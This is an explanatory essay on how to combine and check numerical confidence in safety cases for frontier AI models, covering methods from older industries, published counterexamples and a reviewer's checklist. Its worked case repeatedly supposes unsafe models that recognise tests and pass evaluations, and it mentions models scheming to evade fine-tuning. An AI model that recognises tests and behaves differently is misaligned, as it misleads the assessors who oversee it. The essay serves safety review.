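Evidence is **nested** when one item covers everything the others cover. The others then add nothing, so the combined confidence is the highest individual confidence. Subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 have a combined confidence of 0.9.

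**Disjoint evidence** covers separate parts of the problem, such as different hazards, and the contributions are added together. In the authors' example, one hazard alone accounts for 60% of the risk, another alone for 30%, and everything else for 10%. Confidences of 90%, 95% and 80% in these parts, weighted by their shares of the risk, sum to 90.5%.

Bloomfield and Rushby still multiply confidences when each step of an argument builds on the ones before it. In an example from Barrett and colleagues, the steps are detecting an attack, revising the safety case and taking the model offline. Taking the model offline is defined as following the earlier steps, so the confidence in it is already conditional on their success. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the product is exact in this case and does not require independence.

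They suggest trying the alternatives when an assessor doesn't know how the evidence is related. Two subclaims with 49% confidence each give 74% if they are independent, 49% if they overlap completely and 98% if they are disjoint. They note that there is more room for error when the individual confidences are low. That is true in percentage points, but less so when comparing the ratio of remaining doubt. With complete overlap, the 95% and 90% in their testing example combine to 95%. This leaves 5% doubt, ten times the 0.5% they calculate, a difference that matters for a claim about severe harm.

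The choice of rule makes a large difference in the worked case, where each clean result alone gives 77.6% confidence. The combined confidence is 98.9% if the results are diverse, but still 77.6% if they are nested. Adding the individual figures would give more than 100%, because they all address the same risk. When some unsafe models recognise the tests, the correct figure is 83.3%. No single rule gives this figure, because the tests are nested for those models and diverse for the other unsafe models.

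In their revised edition of March 2026, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the method as an additional tool, but they still rely mainly on checking the argument's logic and looking for objections.

### Multiplying doubts counts the prior repeatedly

For two pieces of evidence with confidences x and y, multiplying the doubts gives

$$1 - (1-x)(1-y) = x + y - xy$$

This is MYCIN's formula for two favourable results, but Bloomfield and Rushby apply it to posteriors instead of certainty factors. That counts the prior once for each result, as the "naive Dempster-Shafer" method did in Heckerman's pathology study.

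With prior odds $o$ and n independent results that each have a likelihood ratio L, the two methods leave these doubts:

$$\text{product of doubts: } \frac{1}{(1+oL)^n} \qquad\qquad \text{Bayes: } \frac{1}{1+oL^n}$$

The error can go in either direction, as three clean results show:

| Prior | After one clean result | Product of doubts | Bayes, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 46.4% | 84.6% | 91.2% |
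| 0.5 | 77.6% | 98.9% | 97.6% |
| 0.8 | 93.3% | 99.97% | 99.4% |

An assessor who starts out trusting the developer ends up with far too little doubt (about a twentieth of the correct amount in the last row), while one who starts out sceptical ends up with too much.

Multiplying doubts can raise confidence even when the evidence is worthless. Suppose safe and unsafe models pass a test equally often, so an assessor who starts at 50% confidence stays there after a pass. Multiplying the 50% doubts from three such tests gives 12.5%, which raises confidence to 87.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby would probably exclude these tests, because they first check how well evidence discriminates, using measures such as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. But when several pieces of useful evidence pass this check, multiplying their doubts still counts the prior several times.

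### Evidence that removes concerns

Bloomfield and Rushby justify multiplying doubts by imagining all the scenarios consistent with what the assessor knows. They call each scenario in which the claim is false a "concern". Each piece of evidence eliminates some concerns, and the confidence it provides is the total probability of those it eliminates. Two pieces of evidence together eliminate every concern that either one covers. If testing and static analysis are independent, static analysis covers the same proportion of the concerns that testing left as of those it removed. The proportion left after both is therefore the product of the proportions each would leave on its own.

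Multiplication is correct when applied to the share of unsafe scenarios that remains after each result. In the worked case, a clean benchmark eliminates 74% of the scenarios in which the model is unsafe and leaves 26%. Three independent clean results leave 0.26³, or 1.76%, the same figure as in Bayes' rule. This calculation uses the pass rate of unsafe models, 0.26, not the doubt after one clean result, 0.224. Accounting for the prior and the false alarms once, at the end, then gives a confidence of 97.6%.

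The picture is less accurate about what happens to the eliminated probability. Suppose safe models always pass, so a clean benchmark result rules out only unsafe scenarios. At even odds, the unsafe scenarios total 50 percentage points, and the result removes 37 of them. If all 37 went to the claim, confidence would rise to 87%. Under Bayes' rule, the remaining scenarios share those 37 points in proportion to their probabilities, including the unsafe ones, which still have 13 points. Confidence is therefore 50/63, or 79.4%.

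The two calculations almost agree when the prior is high. From a prior of 95%, both give about 98.7%. Bloomfield and Rushby intend their method for arguments that have already survived a thorough examination, so a high prior is closer to the case they have in mind. However, the double counting of priors gets worse as the prior rises.

The picture also leaves out false alarms, which is why the rule for nested evidence treats the strongest item as a lower limit. In this picture, further evidence can never restore a concern that earlier evidence eliminated. But if safe models often fail one of the tests, further clean results can make a model less likely to be safe.

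### Multiplying by confidence in independence

Bloomfield and Rushby allow for doubt about independence by making it a separate condition and multiplying the combined confidence by the confidence in that condition. In the testing example, 90% confidence that the two methods are sufficiently diverse and independent lowers the result from 99.5% to 89.5%. They comment that diversity adds little when confidence in the condition is low. But 89.5% is below the 95% from testing alone, so adding a favourable static analysis has increased the doubt from 5% to 10.5%.

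The product is a lower limit, because the probability that a claim is true is at least the probability that the claim is true and the condition holds. It is a poor estimate, though, because using it as one assumes that the claim is false whenever the condition fails. Even if testing and static analysis turn out to overlap, the testing evidence still supports the claim.

In *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) handle the same kind of doubt better. They consider a protection system with two software channels that fails only if both channels fail on the same demand. Experiments had shown that separately developed programs tend to fail together more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for any program. Engineers told them about a system that had to fail on no more than one demand in a million.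 The engineers had claimed failure rates of one in 10,000 and one in 100 for the channels, which they considered very pessimistic, and multiplied them, hoping the pessimism would make up for any dependence.

Littlewood and Povyakalo object that this trades caution about one thing for optimism about another, without checking whether the amounts match. They ask the assessor for a probability that the channels are no worse than independent. If d is the doubt about this, and A is the better channel, the system's probability of failure is at most

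$$(1-d)\,p_A\,p_B + d\,p_A$$

If dependence is worse than expected, the system still can't fail more often than its better channel. Suppose two channels each fail once in 1,000 demands, and there is a 10% chance that dependence is worse than expected. The upper limit on the system's failure probability is then about one in 10,000, almost all of it due to the doubt about dependence. After 2,000 demands without a system failure, the limit falls to about one in 48,000.

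Applying the same formula to the doubts from testing and static analysis gives 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.95%, so confidence is about 99% instead of 89.5%. This is only an analogy, because the calculation still uses posteriors. The strongest item is a safe fallback only if false alarms do not matter.

The worked case illustrates both corrections. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the three evaluations are independent and assumes the Fréchet worst case otherwise. The probability of three clean results is then 0.9 × 0.729 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.726 for a safe model and 0.9 × 0.0176 + 0.1 × 0.26 = 0.042 for an unsafe one. Starting from even odds, the assessor's confidence that the model is safe is 94.6%. Multiplying the 97.6% confidence under independence by 90% would have given 87.9%.

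### Taking the worst prior that fits

Littlewood and Povyakalo's limit is an example of conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, considers every prior consistent with those beliefs, and reports the posterior from the least favourable one.

The method formalises an argument from engineering practice. When the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the UK was being licensed in the early 1990s, experts could not agree that its main protection software would fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. The regulators eventually accepted one in 1,000. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recall an argument from that time that someone reasonably confident of the stronger figure could treat the weaker one as certain, and they work out when this is justified.

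In one of their examples, an expert is 99% confident that the software's probability of failure on a demand is below 0.0005, and can say nothing more. The worst prior that fits puts 99% of the probability at exactly 0.0005 and the other 1% on software that always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

$$0.99 \times 0.0005 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.010495$$

This is 21 times the figure the expert was 99% sure of, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. To claim one failure in 1,000 without any tests, an expert would have to be 99.91% confident of one failure in 10,000.

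Now suppose the software handles 50 demands without failing. It can't be software that always fails, so the least favourable prior changes. It now puts the 1% at a failure probability of about 0.02. Much worse software would probably have failed during the 50 demands, and much better software would add little to the risk. Bayes' rule multiplies each part of the prior by its chance of surviving 50 demands, which leaves weights of 0.9656 and 0.00364:

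$$\frac{0.0005 \times 0.9656 + 0.02 \times 0.00364}{0.9656 + 0.00364} = 0.000573$$

Fifty successful demands have removed most of what the doubt added to the figure. With more of them, the figure approaches 0.0005 but never goes below it, unless the expert also gives some probability to the software having no faults.

An assessor can use the same approach for test recognition. Suppose they can defend only the statement "I am 90% sure that at most 5% of unsafe models recognise tests". The worst prior consistent with this statement assigns 90% probability to exactly 5% of unsafe models recognising tests and 10% probability to all of them doing so. The average share is then 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1, or 14.5%, so three clean results give a confidence of 87.2%, compared with 95.1% if the assessor were certain of the 5% figure.

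More clean results hardly help here, because test recognition limits confidence to 87.3%. With software, a long record without failures is evidence against the worst case, because bad software fails sooner or later. To reach 95% with three clean results, the assessor would need a stronger belief, such as being 97% sure that at most 2% of unsafe models recognise tests. That belief would have to come from research on test recognition.

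Later work extends the method to other kinds of partial knowledge. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Proofs of Conservative Confidence Bounds on PFD, Using Claims of Improved Reliability*, derive the lowest posterior confidence in a reliability target under various constraints on the prior. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops the assumption that test outcomes are independent. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, note that even small departures from independence can have a significant effect. They find the worst case for an expert who gives probabilities for several ranges of failure rates, and show that the result approaches ordinary Bayesian updating as the ranges narrow. An assessor who can justify more beliefs therefore gets a less pessimistic figure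 without having to invent a complete prior.

Salako and Muhammad also stress that conservatism is "relative, not absolute". Which prior is worst depends on the claim and on the test results. Suppose the developer in the worked case knows that 26% of unsafe models pass each test but not how many of them recognise tests. After three clean results, the cautious assumption is that as many as possible do, which gives 77.6%. After two clean results and an alarm, it is that none do, which gives 61.8%. An assessor who fixed a "pessimistic" rate of test recognition before seeing the results could therefore be too generous to a model with a mixed record.

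## Checking a confidence stated in a safety case

A reviewer can't tell from a stated "97.6% confidence" whether the developer assumed the results were independent, counted the prior several times or averaged away a serious doubt. In the worked case, the same three clean results justify only 83.3% confidence if one in five unsafe models recognises tests, so the reviewer has to check the method as well as its inputs.

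### Twelve methods and their counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or something close to it, and one used a weighted average. Most proposers had supported their method only with a worked example that gave a plausible answer. Such an example cannot show that a method is reliable, although a single implausible answer is a reason to doubt it.

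The two NASA researchers first reproduced each published example to make sure they understood the method. Then they looked for a variant that gave an implausible answer, keeping the original structure, weights and formulas where they could so that the result would be hard to dismiss as a misuse of the method. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve methods. They had no worked example to reproduce for two of the others, and the example for the third was poorly suited to plausible variants.

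One of the nine is a Dempster-Shafer method by Ayoub and colleagues. In the NASA variant, a system has 21 hazards, and the claim is that engineers have eliminated or sufficiently reduced all of them. Mathematical proofs support the claim with a score of 0.8 for each of the first 20 hazards, and fault analysis and testing support it with a score of 0.815 for the last. The method averages the scores with equal weights, which gives 0.801.

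Suppose someone entered the wrong premises into the proof software for hazard 20, so the proof is worthless. The score for that hazard drops to 0.05, but the average drops only to 0.765. If operating records show instead that hazard 21 occurs far more often than the limit allows, the average is 0.777. Ayoub and colleagues judged an argument by comparing its score with the remaining uncertainty, and all three versions pass that test. But a single uncontrolled hazard makes the claim false, so averaging the scores is the wrong way to calculate confidence in the claim.

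Graydon and Holloway also merged hazards 1 to 19 into one, without changing the system or the evidence, and reported that the score fell from 0.765 to 0.079. This looks like an arithmetic slip, because 0.079 is the sum of the three remaining scores divided by 21. Dividing by three gives 0.555, and the argument would then still pass the test they say it fails. Their objection holds in a weaker form, because the score still falls and merging hazards shouldn't change it.

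Another counterexample concerns a Bayesian network by Zhao and colleagues. An assessor is 90% confident that engineers have eliminated two known hazards and 85% confident that the list of hazards is complete. The network gives 89.5% confidence that the system is safe. Graydon and Holloway changed only the confidence in the list:

| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Published confidence that the system is safe |
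|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89.996% |
| 85% | 89.460% |
| 0.1% | 86.404% |

An assessor who is almost certain that the list has gaps would still be 86% confident in the system. Confidence stays this high because of Zhao and colleagues' table of conditional probabilities, which they called "very arbitrary". It gives the premises at least a 0.8 probability of being adequate even when the list is incomplete, so confidence in safety can't fall below 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%.

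The published percentages do not follow from the printed inputs, which give 74.7% in the last row. Changing one input from the printed 85% to 20% reproduces the published percentages. The objection holds with either value, but a reviewer who recalculated the figures would have caught the discrepancy.

A third counterexample shows how a method can discard information about dependence. The manual for SERENE, a project on safety and Bayesian networks, describes a network that combines estimates of how often a system fails and how severe its failures are. Graydon and Holloway invented two systems with the same set of failure frequencies and the same set of severities. In one, the worst failure happens once in a billion uses, and in the other, once in a thousand. The network gives both the same result because it doesn't record which severity goes with which frequency. Separate pass rates for three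 evaluations similarly don't show whether the same unsafe models pass all three.

Only two of the twelve methods came with an empirical test. Cyra and Górski had 31 master's students assess short arguments on a five-point scale. The students' answers typically differed from the method's by 0.66 to 1.10 points, about as much as their answers changed when they assessed the same argument again. But Cyra and Górski had used the same data to set the method's parameters. Nair and colleagues presented their method to 21 safety experts. Thirteen agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, and eight were neutral. This is weak evidence because the experts had no data on the method's accuracy.

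Graydon and Holloway suggest three better tests:

- Different people who apply the method to the same argument should get similar results.
- Different acceptable arguments for the same system should also give similar results.
- Across many systems, higher confidence should go with fewer accidents.

### Does checking the logic first solve the problem?

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of these counterexamples attach numbers to arguments that assessors should already have rejected. In their approach, assessors first check that the argument is logically sound, meaning that the subclaims together entail the main claim and the evidence is good enough to accept each subclaim as true. Critics then look for objections, which the developer has to resolve or explicitly accept as minor. Nobody calculates a confidence until these steps are finished.

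This deals with the worthless proof, because no assessor who knew the proof was worthless would accept that engineers had eliminated hazard 20. The main claim would then be unsupported and the assessment would stop. The operating records for hazard 21 would count as an objection that the developer had to resolve.

The reply works less well for a subclaim that is weak but still acceptable. Suppose assessors are 99% confident in each of 20 subclaims and 70% confident in another, and accept all 21 as true. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a logical check can't express this difference. They expect the calculation to reveal it, but whether it does depends on the formula. With equal weights, the weak subclaim lowers the average only from 99.0% to 97.6%, but lowers the product from 81% to 57%. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest the product as a supplementary warning in such cases. A reviewer can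 also ask for the lowest confidence in the list.

Bloomfield and Rushby call the objection about relabelling hazards contrived. In their version, subclaims with confidences of 95% and 50% average 72.5%. Replacing the first with ten smaller subclaims, each also at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. They answer that each smaller subclaim would have a lower confidence, just as a tenth of a test campaign gives less confidence than the whole.

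That may be true of test campaigns but not of hazards. If someone is 95% confident that engineers have eliminated all ten hazards, they must be at least 95% confident about each one. It is better to weight subclaims by their share of the risk, which Bloomfield and Rushby's own rule for separate parts of a problem allows. If the first subclaim carries half the weight, its ten parts carry 5% each, and the total stays at 72.5%.

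For the incomplete hazard list, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the 90% by the confidence in the list. They get 76.5% when that confidence is 85% and 89.9% when it is 99.9%. They quote the pessimistic case as 0.01% instead of the NASA report's 0.1%, and say the argument would fail the logical check. Multiplying anyway would give 0.009%.

This fixes the lack of sensitivity by going to the other extreme. A system may be safe even if its hazard list has gaps, because the missing hazards may be minor or existing safeguards may cover them. The full calculation is

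$$P(\text{safe}) = P(\text{complete})\,P(\text{safe} \mid \text{complete}) + P(\text{incomplete})\,P(\text{safe} \mid \text{incomplete})$$

Multiplying sets the last probability to zero, while the published results of Zhao and colleagues' network imply that it is about 86%. If the assessor thinks it is 30%, confidence in safety is 81% with the original list and 30% with the discredited list. The reviewer should ask for this probability, because the assessor can use either formula without stating it.

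Bloomfield and Rushby's approach avoids the worst of the counterexamples, as they say. But avoiding known counterexamples doesn't show that the resulting figures are accurate, so it can't replace the three tests that Graydon and Holloway want.

Checking the logic first helps catch shared causes only if someone thinks of them. In the worked case, a reviewer who saw the condition "the three results are independent" written out could ask about test recognition and reject the argument. If nobody had thought of test recognition, reviewers would probably accept the condition.

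### A cyber-misuse argument with numbers

In 2025, Barrett and colleagues applied an earlier version of Bloomfield and Rushby's approach to frontier AI. They started from a published template for arguing that a model lacks the ability to cause serious harm through cyberattacks.

The probability estimates came from an adapted version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Fifty instances of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, replaced the human experts and were assigned 40 roles, such as macroeconomist and policy analyst. The rounds stopped when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below ten percentage points, or after five rounds.

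Barrett and colleagues first tested the panel on 100 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than the site's. They then asked the panel how likely each of eight doubts about the cyber template was to prove justified. It gave 62% to 73% for seven of them, including the concern that developers have an incentive not to shut a model down, and 19% for the eighth, that a model would scheme to get around fine-tuning.

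When the researchers ran the panel ten times, the estimates for each doubt had a standard deviation of only four to seven points. The researchers count this reproducibility as an advantage over human experts, but Graydon and Holloway had already noted that a method that always reports medium confidence would be perfectly repeatable. Because 50 instances of one model have the same training, they may all make the same mistake, which running them again wouldn't remove. In Kohli's study of graders, even nine models from seven families counted as only about two independent judges.

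The panel did not supply the figures for the best-known part of the study, the claim that a developer could detect a new kind of attack and take its model offline within seven days. Barrett and colleagues assumed those for illustration. For each step, they multiplied the confidence that the evidence gives by the confidence in a condition, for example that a shutdown drill represents real circumstances:

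| Step | Confidence from evidence | Confidence in the condition | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects the attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 48% |
| Staff revise the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 81% |
| The developer takes the model offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 56% |

Multiplying the three products gives 21.8%. A further factor of 0.8, for the assumption that the steps follow one another without delay, reduces this to 17%. The other formula adds the doubts about the three steps, which are 52%, 19% and 44%. They total 115%, so confidence is zero.

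Both calculations are correct. Zero is the lower Fréchet bound for the three steps, the lowest confidence possible under any dependence between them (the upper bound is 48%), while 21.8% assumes that they are independent. A reviewer who saw only "0%" or "22%" would need to know which formula the developer had used.

The exercise was more useful for deciding what to work on. One doubt was that attacks might go undetected, since some past attacks went unnoticed for weeks. Another was that managers under pressure might keep the model online. Barrett and colleagues assumed that resolving the first doubt would raise the detection figure from 0.6 to 0.85, which raises the total from 17% to 25%. They assumed that resolving the second would raise the shutdown figure from 0.8 to 0.9, which raises the total to 20%.

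This ranking is more reliable than the totals, because errors elsewhere in the argument change the total but not the order. The formula multiplies its figures, so resolving the first doubt raises the total by 42% and resolving the second raises it by 12.5%, whatever the other figures are.

To set priorities, Barrett and colleagues also considered how likely each doubt was to be justified and how much work it would take to investigate. The first doubt scored 1.38 and the second 0.85. Barrett and colleagues warn that the choice of weights can greatly affect these scores.

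Like Bloomfield and Rushby, they conclude that such numbers are good for comparisons and "what if" experiments but should not be trusted as an absolute confidence. They suggest that developers and regulators could more realistically aim for a detailed shared understanding of the risks and of how rigorously the developer has dealt with them.

### What AI developers report

Feakins and colleagues found that the vast majority of analyses in published work on safety cases for frontier AI are qualitative. They accept qualitative analysis as a legitimate method and doubt that many of the quantitative methods from older industries will work for systems as unpredictable as large AI models.

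The numbers developers publish are mostly rates of behaviour in tests. For example, Feakins and colleagues cite a result by OpenAI and Apollo Research that a training method called deliberative alignment can cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and they describe this as an implicit argument that the method reduces risk. A scheming rate under 1% is not the same as 99% confidence that the model is safe. To get a confidence from it, a reviewer would need to know how often an unsafe model would score that low, for instance because it recognised the tests.

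Anthropic stated its overall verdict on the risk of Claude Opus 4.8 in words rather than as a number. It addressed one shared cause of the evaluation results by repeating some tests with evaluation awareness suppressed, but the results don't give the probability that an unsafe model would pass all the evaluations.

A confidence figure also needs an argument to apply to. Feakins and colleagues criticise the cyber template for supporting the claim that a model "poses no risk of novel cyberattack" directly with evidence, without explaining why the evidence is enough. Barrett and colleagues expanded this claim into the steps about detection and shutdown. The template already listed developers' reluctance to shut a model down as a doubt, but Barrett and colleagues tied it to a particular step, so they could calculate how much it affected the total.

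Feakins and colleagues' main criticism is that AI safety cases concentrate on tests at deployment and neglect earlier decisions. Those decisions also matter for the prior. Evidence about how a developer chose its training data, or how it responded to problems during training, could justify a higher prior, and a model can't distort that evidence by recognising a test. In the worked case with test recognition, raising the prior from 50% to 80% would raise the confidence after three clean results from 83.3% to 95.2%. The developer would have to present that evidence separately, so that a reviewer could check that the higher prior was based on more than trust in the company.

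Frontier AI has no engineering standard like those for cars and aircraft, so it is also unclear what a given confidence would permit. Feakins and colleagues see AI developers' capability and safety levels as a possible equivalent, but each company sets its own. They describe older industries in which regulators, users and developers decide how much remaining risk to tolerate, and a named "risk owner" accepts it or pays to reduce it further. Graydon and Holloway similarly complained that few proposers of the twelve methods explained how to turn the output into a decision, so a reader couldn't tell whether 80% was plenty or far too little.

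### Should a safety case state a number at all?

People can interpret the same verbal statement of confidence differently. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. Officials interpreted the assessment that the plan had a "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. Similarly, one reader of a safety case may take "high confidence" to mean 80% and another 99%.

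A number also lets the decision-maker calculate what a mistake would cost. Bloomfield and Rushby use the formula

$$R = P_{ok} R_{ok} + (1 - P_{ok}) R_{\neg ok}$$

where $P_{ok}$ is the confidence that the safety argument is correct, $R_{ok}$ is the risk if it is, and $R_{\neg ok}$ is the risk without that assurance. Suppose a safe model has a one in a million chance of causing a serious incident in a year and an unsafe one has a one in 100 chance. With 97.6% confidence, the overall chance is about one in 4,200. With 83.3%, it is about one in 600. Nearly all of this risk comes from the possibility that the model is unsafe, so the assumption of independence makes it look seven times smaller.

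Calculating a numerical confidence requires knowing how strongly each kind of evidence supports each kind of claim, and Graydon and Holloway found no trustworthy source for this. They also doubt that the detailed methods would be practical for a full safety case, which may contain thousands of reasoning steps and pieces of evidence. Zhao and colleagues' method needs nine probabilities and a conditional table for every step. Another method needs at least 51 diagram elements for every piece of evidence.

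People can also trust a precise figure more than they should. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986. Engineers had serious concerns about its rubber seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk. Graydon and Holloway add that a systematic method can still produce consistent errors, and that the lack of a better alternative doesn't justify relying on an unproven calculation.

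Many practitioners share these doubts. Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who work with safety cases. According to a summary by Barrett and colleagues, 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods, five had no opinion or were unclear, and one was positive. That person had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful estimates for them.

These objections are strong reasons not to approve a model just because a calculation came out above 95%, but weaker reasons to leave the calculation out. An assessor who writes "three clean evaluations give us high confidence" is also assuming something about how often unsafe models pass all three, and a reviewer can't test that assumption until someone writes it down. Graydon and Holloway, Bloomfield and Rushby, and Barrett and colleagues disagree about how useful the numbers are, but none of them would base the decision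 on a number alone.

A developer should state a confidence number with its inputs and a range, and should also state the doubt. Barrett and colleagues advise describing risks by their bad outcomes, because people take more risks when they hear only about the likely good outcome. A fall in confidence from 97.6% to 83.3% may seem less serious than the same change stated as a rise in doubt from 2.4% to 16.7%.

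### A checklist for the reviewer

Suppose a developer requires 95% confidence and submits the worked case with the statement "three clean evaluations give 97.6% confidence that the model is safe to deploy within the stated scope". The reviewer should ask five questions:

1. **What was the prior, and what supports it?** From a prior of 50%, a confidence of 97.6% requires a likelihood ratio of about 41. From a prior of 80%, it requires only about 10. With the likelihood ratio in hand, reviewers can apply their own prior. Someone who starts at 20% would reach 91.2%, even if the results are independent.

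2. **How often would an unsafe model pass each evaluation?** The developer should say which faulty models it tested, or admit that the rate is a guess. The worked case uses 0.26. If the rate were 0.5, three independent clean results would give only 85.4%. A statement that the test is "rigorous" does not answer the question.

3. **Which causes could affect several results?** The developer should list the graders, prompts, test items and documents that the evaluations have in common, and say how likely an unsafe model is to recognise the tests. The reviewer should look for a route by which one unsafe model could pass everything.

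4. **Which formula did the developer use, and what went into it?** Multiplying doubts that already include the prior would give 98.9% here, not 97.6%. Graydon and Holloway recommend starting with extreme cases, and three are easy to try. A test that safe and unsafe models pass equally often should leave the confidence at the prior. A second copy of the same report should change nothing. If a claim requires every step to hold, removing the evidence for one step should lower the confidence sharply.

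5. **What is the figure if independence fails?** It is 83.3% if one in five unsafe models recognises tests, and it could be as low as 72.9% if the assessor knows only the separate pass rates. The developer should also state how common test recognition would have to be to change the decision.

If the developer has measured the pass rate of 0.26, the answer to the last question here is 3.5%. The reviewer can therefore ask for evidence that fewer than 3.5% of unsafe models recognise these tests. If the developer can't provide that evidence, a fourth evaluation of the same kind would help much less than an evaluation that test recognition can't affect.
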